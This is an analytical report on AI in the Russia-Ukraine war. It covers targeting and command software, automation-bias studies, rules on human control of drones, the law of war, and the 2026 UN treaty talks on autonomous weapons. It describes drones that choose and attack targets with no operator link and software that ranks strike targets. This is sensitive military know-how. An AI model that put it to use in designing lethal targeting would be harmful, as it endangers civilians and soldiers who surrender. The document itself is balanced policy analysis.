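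Shcherbinin insisted that Svod informs troops and doesn't automate command. This fits CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which finds that Russia has stopped prioritizing one comprehensive automated command system.

He also described a more ambitious kind of software, which he compared to the products of Palantir and the American arms company Anduril. It builds a constantly updated model of the battlefield in which AI identifies objects and the links between them. It can recommend what to strike or jam and pick the most suitable weapon by speed, range, accuracy and cost. According to Kommersant, Russia is introducing such systems and has some in combat trials. But Shcherbinin was describing what these systems can do in general, and didn't say the Russian ones had recommended any real targets.

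The ministry also runs an advisory system built on a large language model and a platform on which several AI agents work with restricted documents. Российская газета reported in July that military command bodies use the advisory system in their everyday work, which sounds more like administrative work than targeting. The most worrying claim comes from a senior Ukrainian air defence commander, who told Reuters in April that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the time needed to plan each one.

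On this evidence, the two armies are at a similar stage. Both widely use information-sharing systems and are still testing software that recommends targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that Ukraine was still ahead. That is plausible, because Delta was in use throughout Ukraine's army about a year before Svod reached all six Russian groupings, but nobody outside the two ministries can measure the gap.

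### How a suggestion becomes a decision

Tsvok says AI recommends and a human makes the final decision in Ukraine's model. Whether the officer really decides depends on how much the software has already settled before the officer looks at the screen.

| What the officer sees | What the software has settled | What the officer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A map of everything that people have reported | Almost nothing | Pick any target on it |
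| Alerts from drone video | Which moments of video get a second look | Reject a false alert, but not notice a missed truck |
| The ten most important targets | Which other targets stay out of sight | Strike out some of the ten or change their order |
| One plan, with targets and units | What to attack, in what order and with whom | Accept it, change it or start again |

According to Andreasen, Delta combines the map with the alerts. SPECTR and the Russian software being tested are meant to provide something closer to the list or the plan.

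Software might show an officer ten of the 200 possible targets in a sector. If the officer studies them carefully and rejects two, the software has excluded 95 percent of the targets and the officer 1 percent, even though the officer made every final decision. Nobody decided to spare the 190 targets the software left out. Andrey Zubarev, a researcher in Moscow, thinks this kind of filtering has already begun. In the Gaidar Institute's *Andrey Zubarev*, he argues that AI determines which options reach commanders and that such systems are a bigger risk than autonomous drones, though he also calls the technology fragmented and unreliable.

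A ranking also depends on what its designers set the software to maximize. Tsvok told LB.ua that the objective was to eliminate 50,000 Russian personnel a month, but in the same interview he spoke of finding the most strategically important chain of targets. These aims would produce different lists, since a program that counts casualties would rank four soldiers in a trench above the truck, while one designed to disrupt supply would put the truck first. An officer who sees only the list may not know which aim produced it.

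Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement or other evidence points the other way. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed several hundred people a series of aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian and shown for less than a second. They then showed one picture again without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answers.

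The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, people reversed their decision more than half the time, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from around 70 percent to little better than chance. The researchers had asked them to take the task seriously and had shown them pictures of what a drone strike does to civilians.

The participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against, whereas a Delta user can replay the video or ask the drone's crew what they saw. The participants were also civilians with no experience of the robot's mistakes. So the two-thirds figure shouldn't carry over directly to a Ukrainian command post. But smoke, dust and bad camera angles often leave officers unsure too, and uncertainty made the participants defer to the robot.

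People using an automated aid also overlook what it misses. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. This matters for Avengers because it misses about three in ten targets, by the ministry's own figure. The ministry says AI cuts the time analysts spend searching images and video by up to 90 percent. Analysts spent much of that time looking at images with nothing in them, but searching was also how they found targets the software now misses.

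Training may help, but a small amount may not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives thousands of officers a short course on a new program could easily put many of them in the middle group.

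Ukrainian soldiers may distrust the software at first. When LB.ua's interviewers told Tsvok that some units prefer to do things themselves, he replied that units change their minds once they see results. The danger begins then. Software that has been right forty times in a row has earned some trust, but an officer who has stopped checking won't notice if the forty-first target it suggests is a decoy or a civilian lorry.

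Time pressure makes checking harder, but more so at some stages than others. The 200,218 hits in June come to fewer than five a minute along the entire front, shared among a great many crews, so people can still make those decisions one at a time. But troops add more than eight million objects to Delta's map each month, about three every second, and nobody can review them all for possible strikes. Many aren't targets, and software will almost certainly do more and more of the filtering.

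Tsvok expects the pressure to extend to the final decision too. He told Hunder that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down, and asked how humans could keep up with what the systems propose. An army in that position would be tempted to keep a human in the process but allow less time to think.

Ukraine could measure whether its officers still make the decisions themselves. Delta already keeps a history of each target, and a planning system could record every suggestion and what the officer did with it. A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove much by itself, since officers ought to accept good advice. A more revealing test would be to put deliberate mistakes in the target lists during exercises, such as an ambulance labelled as an army truck, and count how many of them officers catch when they have a minute for each target and when they have five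 seconds.

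## Why Ukraine asks for a slowdown while it automates its own weapons

Ukraine is testing SPECTR with combat units and wants AI on every front-line drone, while its president asks the world for a slowdown on lethal weapons. The two positions are compatible if Ukraine would accept limits only together with Russia. That depends on several claims about the war, some stronger than others.

### The argument for doing both

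Ukrainian officials have made the parts of this argument at different times. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Weapons that choose their own targets endanger everyone, including Ukrainians.
2. Russia will keep developing them unless someone makes it stop.
3. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and automation lets it fight with fewer people at the front.

So Ukraine should automate until the war ends or a common limit binds both armies.

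On this view, Ukraine would be better off with a common limit than with a race, but worst off if it held back while Russia didn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when both sides reason the same way, and a country in that position can consistently ask for a common limit while it arms. Zelenskyy came close to this view in his 2025 speech. According to the text published by the President of Ukraine, he said, "If a nation wants peace, it still has to work on weapons," and called this reality "sick".

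The claim about danger is sound for autonomous target selection. Both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, and Ukraine's own recognition software has to mark some vehicles as hard to tell apart. A drone choosing its own targets near the front could hit its own side. The claim is much weaker for terminal guidance, because a pilot has looked at the target. Zelenskyy's appeal covered lethal weapons in general, so the slowdown he asked for would affect both.

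Russia shows little sign of stopping on its own. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* traces its progress from a crude fake video of Zelenskyy in March 2022 to strike drones with some AI on board three years later. Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Mariana Betsa, told the General Assembly on 1 September 2026 that Kyiv saw no Russian willingness to continue peace talks, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine*. Citing The Washington Post, NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports that Russian and American negotiators had weakened a UN text on AI weapons.

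It is less clear that Russia would refuse a limit that bound both sides, because Ukraine doesn't seem to have offered one. It did make such an offer on energy. RBC-Ukraine reported on the day of the speech that Kyiv was ready to stop striking Russian energy sites if Moscow stopped attacking Ukraine's. In the passage on AI, Zelenskyy appealed to the world but named nothing that Ukraine would give up. He may have thought an offer pointless. A strike on a power station is visible, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, so neither side could check the other's promise without reading its code.

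Ukraine is short of soldiers. In January 2025 Zelenskyy said it had 880,000 people under arms, against about 600,000 Russians in the invading force. But Ukraine's troops had to cover the whole country, while Russia could concentrate on a few stretches of front and replace its losses from a population several times larger. A year later Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million people who had avoided mobilization.

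CSIS describes Ukraine's AI drones as a way to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in the fighting. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* partly credits better use of drones for Ukraine's stronger defence, but says combining drones with infantry and artillery contributed much more.

The shortage also justifies some kinds of automation much better than others. At the hit rates CSIS collected, an ordinary pilot needs 6.7 flights per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it. If a flight takes 20 minutes, guidance cuts the pilot's time per hit from 134 minutes to about 27. If the drone also chose the target, the pilot would save perhaps ten more seconds per flight. Software could also handle the rest of the flight while a person still approves the target, as long as the radio link works. Removing the person helps most where jamming cuts the link early or where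 many targets arrive at once, as in air defence.

So the argument supports most of what Ukraine is known to have built. It supports letting drones pick human targets only where no link to an operator can survive, and even there the danger to civilians and Ukraine's own troops counts against using them.

### Forecast, plea or pressure on allies

According to the presidency's summary of the 2026 speech, which is mostly about pressure on Russia, the world must deprive Russia of any ability to wage war and "force it to de-escalate". In 2025, Zelenskyy had already linked stopping Russia to the arms race. Ukrinform's *Zelensky* reports that he said that if stopping Russia took weapons or pressure, "it must be done now". According to the United Nations summary of that speech, he argued that stopping Russia now was cheaper than wondering who would first build a simple drone with a nuclear warhead.

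A post on Zelenskyy's Telegram channel helps explain his appeal for a slowdown. In it, he said he expected an end to the war to slow the development of lethal weapons, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported on 24 September. If peace would slow that development, he did not need to propose a limit on Ukraine's own factories. He also hoped to end the war by winter with Donald Trump's help, according to RBC-Ukraine. His warning about 2027 added a reason to end it before that year.

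Peace would probably slow some of this work, but it wouldn't stop it. Developers would lose their daily supply of combat footage and the chance to test each new version within days. But the US Army has already bought thousands of interceptors proven in Ukraine, Swarmer now has public shareholders, and both armies would use a ceasefire to prepare for the next attack.

Zelenskyy's speech was mainly a plea for peace on terms that would require allied pressure, and the forecast made that plea more urgent. This purpose would explain why he gave a date but no details, though it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

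### What Ukraine requires of the human operator

*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Lucile Brizard's August 2026 article in UNITED24 Media, gives the most direct recent account of the rules. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state outlet, so it has an interest in presenting Ukraine's conduct well. Brizard writes that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", but that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons.

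Both statements can be true, since a ministry can instruct its units without adopting a public policy. But without a public policy, outsiders can't check what counts as verifying a target. A pilot who locks on from 500 metres has verified the target in one sense, but can't verify it in the final stages if the link then fails. The word "interception" is also puzzling, because it usually refers to air defence, where practice seems looser than the rule.

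Official and expert statements from 2025 and 2026 differ more by type of system than by date:

| System | What the person does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted drones, March 2025 | Oversees decisions to attack | CSIS |
| Interceptors in general, May 2026 | Mostly watches, and can cancel | Hrytseniuk, head of Brave1 |
| A new automated interceptor, June 2026 | Selects the target and orders the attack | Defence ministry |
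| Command software, 2026 | Makes the final decision | Tsvok, head of the Defence AI Centre |
| Autonomous weapons, August 2026 | Verifies the target | Ministry rules, as Brizard describes them |

Air defence is the clearest exception to the rule that a person approves each target, and officials defend it openly. There is no public sign that the ministry has relaxed the rule for attacks on people and vehicles, but there are signs that it may come under pressure to do so. Tsvok expects people to become the slow part of the process one day. Fedorov, who ran the defence ministry for part of 2026, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

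The growing number of AI drones is weak evidence that Ukraine is loosening human control over its weapons. In early 2025 an expert said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that some autonomous functions were in use at the front, but not fully autonomous systems. By July 2026 AI drones were attacking Russian supply lines in large numbers, according to the newsletter Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Its subheading calls the drones autonomous, but a pilot may still have chosen each target.

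A reported strike by ten drones near Bakhmut, about two years before Brizard's article, is much harder to reconcile with the rule. The drones were all programmed before launch, and Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that they had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones into the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

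Brizard calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. They are one man's account of an attack nobody watched, and the rule may not have existed yet. But he had little reason to invent a story that embarrasses his own side, except perhaps to advertise what Ukrainian engineers can do. If he is right, Ukraine used such drones some months before the first known combat use of Russia's V2U. That would weaken the claim that Ukraine is automating only to keep up.

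### What weapons makers said about the warning

RBC-Ukraine asked experts and manufacturers about the warning for its article of 7 October 2026. The Ukrainian Council of Weapons Makers, an industry association, replied that Zelenskyy was describing a trend already under way. It said that in most combat systems the algorithm does the detection and the hardest calculations, while a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire.

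That fits the evidence on guided FPV drones. But "most" is vague, and with more than 70 AI systems in use, it could mean that either two or thirty of them have no person in the loop. The council's members also sell these weapons, and a promise of human control makes the weapons easier to sell to European governments and gives regulators less reason to step in.

Serhii Honcharov, executive director of NAUDI, an association of Ukrainian defence companies, said the battlefield can change greatly in three months, let alone a year. He added that Ukraine's forces were rushing to use robots to move people away from the line of contact. Recent events support his point about the pace of change. Russia's launches of jet-powered drones, for example, more than quadrupled between June and July 2026.

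Rapid change doesn't necessarily mean that machines will make more decisions, and it makes any forecast for 2027 less certain, whether the forecast is for more machine decisions or fewer. NAUDI's members gain if the state believes it must buy quickly, because quick purchases leave less time for testing.

Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the AI developer Winstars.AI, expected reaction time to change first. There are often several steps between detecting a target and acting on it, and people have to pass on and assess information at each one. He said the reaction becomes several times faster if an algorithm takes over part of that work. He added that a drone with onboard navigation and recognition depends less on GPS and on a link to its operator.

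His company develops this kind of technology, so he has a reason to see slow reactions as a problem for AI to solve. Shared maps and local authority to fire can produce similar gains, as they seem to have done in the Khartiia Corps, where people still approve fire. But Sofyna also warned that more serious consequences may arise where nobody expects them now, a warning that does little to promote the technology.

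None of the three rejected Zelenskyy's warning, but none gave a figure for how many attacks machines decide today. Their answers are consistent with people still choosing nearly every target in 2027.

### The defence of battlefield AI

Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1, told NPR that people decide how tools are used. This is true of a drone that a pilot points at a truck, but less true of the weapon he described in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, because the soldier using it decides whether and where to send it but not whom it kills. In his description, the soldier presses a button in a smartphone app, and the drone finds the target, drops its explosives, assesses the damage and returns.

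The argument from survival is stronger. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He expects this always to clash with humanitarian law to some extent. His prediction is probably right, but it doesn't justify using such means. The law of war binds defenders and invaders alike. Ukraine's right to defend itself, which Betsa invoked at the UN, gives it a reason to fight but doesn't settle which weapons it may use. Russia's leaders also call their war existential, so if that argument excused Ukraine's use of a weapon, it would excuse Russia's too.

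Hoskins also dismisses the official safeguard, keeping a human in the loop, as "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. In his view, operators please everyone when they correctly agree with the AI but change nothing when they correctly disagree. That goes too far, because if the AI marks a school bus as a troop carrier, an operator who refuses to attack could save the people on board. Automation bias is a reason to give operators time and a clear picture, and to record how often they refuse.

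The best part of the defence is that a guided drone that stops an assault may save the lives of Ukrainian soldiers who would otherwise have to hold a trench against it. Critics who want Ukraine to wait for a treaty should count the deaths that waiting could cause. But a pilot can approve that drone's target, so the argument supports using AI in weapons more than it supports removing the person from the decision.

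### Civilians

UN secretary-general António Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in July 2026 and argued for a global ban. He said decisions about life and death must remain exclusively human (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*).

Human decisions have given civilians in Ukraine little protection from drones. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, more than double the 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. They caused about a quarter of all civilian casualties in 2025. Most of the short-range drone casualties came from piloted drones, whose operators usually had a live picture of what they were about to hit.

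Some of those pilots meant to kill civilians. In 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

The president of the UN General Assembly said that civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 were 114 percent higher than in the same period of 2024. That figure includes casualties from missiles, bombs and shells, so it doesn't show how many people were hit by drones, let alone by drones that chose their own targets. The three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia gas station are the best-documented case involving such drones.

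Software doesn't take revenge or shoot out of panic, as defenders of autonomy fairly point out. But an army that wants to hit civilians can put cars and people on the software's target list, and then it doesn't need a pilot willing to attack them. For an army that tries to spare civilians, autonomy helps only if the software makes fewer mistakes than a tired pilot with a poor video feed. Neither Ukraine's army nor Russia's has published error rates that would show whether it does.

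Another reply is that self-targeting drones could operate only where no civilians remain. This works for some stretches of road, which commanders could check shortly before a launch, but not as a general rule for the front. Short-range drones reach only a few dozen kilometres, so nearly all the civilians they hit in 2025 were living, working or travelling close to the fighting.

### Soldiers who surrender

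The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Such cases are common in a drone war. A CSIS study opens with a Russian prisoner recalling that he saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until he surrendered, "only drones". Ukrainian crews have accepted surrenders through drone cameras since at least 2023, and have led the men to Ukrainian lines.

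That takes a person who understands a raised hand and can call off the attack. Developers could train a network to recognize the gesture, but soldiers would soon learn to fake it, and at a distance it covers only a few pixels. If Russian systems recognize a soldier by his weapon, as Beskrestnov claims, a man might escape a drone by throwing his rifle away, but the drone might still attack one who raises his hands with a rifle on his back. If the Bakhmut account is accurate, nobody can know whether either soldier it describes was trying to surrender.

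The most practical solution is to let drones without a link to an operator attack only vehicles and equipment. This would remove most of the problem with surrender, though a truck can also carry wounded men or prisoners.

### Who answers for a mistake

RBC-Ukraine noted in a companion article on the risks that the developer, manufacturer, operator and command could all be responsible if an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. European Council president António Costa warned in 2025 that these weapons threaten "to remove human accountability from decisions of life and death", according to UNRIC.

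Under existing law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use, and a commander who sends a self-targeting drone into a crowded market can't escape responsibility by blaming the drone. But there is a gap in criminal cases, because prosecutors generally have to prove that someone intended the harm or knew it would happen. If the commander sent the drone to an empty road, the developer tested its software properly and the drone still attacked an ambulance, there may be nobody to convict.

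The same is true of many honest mistakes by pilots. But a pilot can testify, and the video often survives at the command post, while a drone with no link usually destroys its record when it explodes. Ukraine could narrow this gap in evidence by logging, before each launch, who is launching the drone, what software it carries and which types of object it is being sent against. It would also have to publish its rules. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that "there's a need, clearly, for clarity."

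### Copies in other hands

Zelenskyy said in 2025 that such weapons could soon reach terrorist groups or criminal cartels, as Censor.NET's *Zelenskyy* reports. The parts are cheap, and anyone can download the kind of recognition program that both armies use.

The usual reply is that Russia, China and hobbyists would carry on even if Ukraine held back, and that is largely true of the hardware and basic software. Networks trained on years of combat footage are harder to obtain, as is knowledge of which methods work under jamming. Ukraine has some control over both. It kept its combat data out of the Delta agreement with Germany, and it could apply the same caution when its companies sell drones abroad. It can do much less about drones that fail to explode and land on the Russian side, where engineers can take them apart as Ukraine's engineers did with the V2U.

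## The dispute over rules at the United Nations and in Washington

International law already limits how Ukraine and Russia may use drones that choose their own targets, but no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. Zelenskyy called for global rules in 2025, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed them since 2014. In November 2026, for the second major conference in a row, they failed to agree even to start negotiating a binding treaty.

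### What the law already requires

Three duties apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. For a crew that has spotted a truck on a dirt road behind the front, they work like this:

- **Distinction.** The crew may attack soldiers and military objects, but not civilians or civilian property. An army truck full of shells is a lawful target and a farmer's lorry isn't.
- **Proportionality.** The crew must hold back if it expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. One truckload of shells wouldn't justify killing everyone at the bus stop beside it.
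- **Precautions.** The crew must do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians. It must also call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

Developers can train a network to help with distinction, at least for tanks and howitzers. Proportionality is much harder for software because it depends on things the camera doesn't show, such as how badly the Russian guns need the shells in a truck. A commander who sends out a self-targeting drone has to judge proportionality in advance for every truck the drone might attack.

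Nobody can call off a drone that has no radio link, but using one isn't automatically illegal. The law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander can take many of them before launch, for example by choosing a road that civilians have left and limiting the flight to ten minutes. But if the commander knows little about who uses the road, the launch itself may break the law.

Russia and Ukraine are also parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Its Article 36 requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result.

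### What a special rule would add

The general law leaves many decisions to the commander. It sets no limit on how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover, and it doesn't require a person to look at each target. A special rule could settle some of these points in advance.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has made the clearest proposal. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present, or that search for people as targets. The other would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships.

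A civilian bus shows why the ICRC wants the second rule. While it carries troops, the bus is a lawful target, but by the time a drone arrives it may have gone back to carrying passengers. A tank doesn't change in this way. The drones already in use in Ukraine would come out quite differently under the two sets of rules:

| Use | General law of war | With the ICRC's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot picks a truck, software steers the last 500 metres | Lawful if the pilot's choice is | No change, since a person chose the target |
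| Interceptor attacks any Shahed in a box of sky | Lawful with enough precautions | Still allowed |
| Drone searches a road for tanks | Depends on what the commander knows | Still allowed |
| Drone searches for cars or locomotives | Depends on who is using them | Banned |
| Drone searches for soldiers | Depends, with a high risk of hitting men who have surrendered | Banned |

The ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also worries that police forces and criminals would get such weapons.

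Neither rule would require a person to approve every target. Ukraine could keep its guided FPV drones and automated interceptors, and a pilot could still attack a car or a soldier. The rules would mainly stop the kind of attack Beskrestnov described, in which a Russian drone follows a railway until it finds a locomotive.

### The draft text in Geneva

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Its separate protocols each cover one kind of weapon or danger. In 2016 its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

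The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can stop a proposal. A proposed ban failed at the December 2021 review conference, where the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among its opponents (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*). In 2023 the members gave the expert group the more modest task of drafting "elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

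The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft and revised it after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some systems and regulating the rest.

The bans cover autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war, including any whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit. Most of this repeats existing law. The part on regulation is more specific. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it:

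- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission by the software without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism;
- a human assessment of the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.

For a drone hunting trucks, the draft's limits might be ten kilometres of road, 20 minutes, military vehicles only and one attack. These limits are useful, but the draft introduces them with "should", which in legal texts normally marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a duty. The human control provisions were therefore fairly weak even before anyone tried to remove them.

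Even so, support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. In September 2025, a group of 42 states declared itself ready to do so, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can still block an agreement.

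### What American and Russian diplomats removed

In its October article on Zelenskyy's warning, RBC-Ukraine wrote that in late September American and Russian diplomats had a provision on human control over AI in lethal weapons removed from a UN draft. The claim comes from a Washington Post investigation published on 26 September, but the changes date from 4 September, when the expert group ended its last session.

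The document is the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It is not binding, but it matters because states were going to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty based on it.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a detailed summary of the Post's findings, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). It reported that the two delegations pushed through heavy changes on the final day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations. Smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, as NV also reports.

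The table compares the earlier drafts with the final report on the three deletions Tan lists and on two changes to the definition.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Target selection must be adequately predictable and reliable (July 2026) | Deleted, according to the Post |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" (December 2025) | Deleted, according to the Post |
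| Human review | A human assesses legal obligations, especially the effects of target selection (December 2025) | Human review of AI-identified targets before a strike deleted, according to the Post |
| Parts of the weapon | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components (December 2025) | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Lethality | Use that kills nobody doesn't exclude a system (December 2025) | Able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life" |

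RBC-Ukraine's summary makes the change sound larger than Tan's list does. Human review of targets before a strike is one very important form of human control, but Tan doesn't report that the general call for human judgement and control disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the final report for not reflecting the group's progress, but still judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch campaigns for human control, so it is unlikely to have accepted a text that dropped it entirely as a basis for negotiations.

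The deletions still matter. The ICRC had asked states in August to keep both the requirement of predictability and the practical detail on human control, calling them essential. A general call for "control" means much less without that detail, because Ukraine's or Russia's defence ministry could say that a commander who draws a box on a map has exercised control.

The new definition has had less attention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that "operating together" could cover much looser combinations than the old wording, such as a network in which one sensor spots the target, a separate program confirms it and any of several weapons attacks. On that reading, command software such as Delta could count as part of an autonomous weapon if it passed targets to a drone with nobody in between. States might then have to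 review whether the software is lawful, as well as the drone. Sari notes that the chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old, so negotiators would probably have to argue about it again.

The emphasis on deadly effects suits the states that wanted a narrow text. China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. That word could let a state argue that a drone meant to destroy empty vehicles or other drones falls outside the definition.

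All 128 countries accepted the report, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Their acceptance is little indication of how many liked it, because under the consensus rule, delegations that wanted a stronger text had to accept this one or leave with nothing after three years.

### The review conference of November 2026

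The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which supports a treaty, followed the wording through the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how a clear majority first backed a binding protocol, then gave it up piece by piece to win over Moscow and Washington.

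| When | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
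| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with prohibitions and restrictions gone |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorized him to accept any negotiations. The session ended just before five in the morning. By then the conference had agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian's report. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describe the same outcome.

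JURIST and Løvold blame both the United States and Russia, while the Guardian stresses Russian objections. According to Løvold, Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. The United States had already helped to weaken the text. Nobody knows whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version, because Russia's refusal meant it never had to choose.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the most ambitious push, to finish a treaty within a year. If they had succeeded, the text would have been due around November 2027. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, so no outcome in Geneva could have produced a binding treaty before about May 2028, after the 2027 date in Zelenskyy's warning.

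### Votes outside Geneva

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A year later it adopted another by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support hardly changed, but the United States, which had voted yes in 2024, joined Russia in voting no.

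The United States also switched to opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general. In 2025 only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected that it might lead to global governance of the technology. The resolution provided for little more than a three-day meeting and a summary of the discussion.

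Ukraine has supported at least the mildest kind of international commitment on military AI. At a summit in February 2026, it was one of 35 countries, out of 85 attending, to sign a declaration on responsible use. The United States and China didn't sign, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports. Because the declaration was voluntary, signing it required very little of Ukraine and doesn't show whether Kyiv would accept a ban that Russia rejected.

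### The American directive

The United States has had its own rule since 2012. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

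This doesn't require an American to approve each strike, though many people think it does. The US government told the Geneva group in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgement can differ across weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. A commander who understands the weapon, the area and the likely targets may exercise enough judgement by deciding to launch it.

The directive works mainly through procedure. It requires realistic testing and a legal review, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. It makes some exceptions:

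- Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. A drone like the Lupynis would normally fall into this group.
- So do supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An automated interceptor guarding an American base could qualify.
- The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

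A weapon like the V2U without a modem would need the full review, but the directive wouldn't ban it. The officials could approve it if they found its testing and safeguards good enough.

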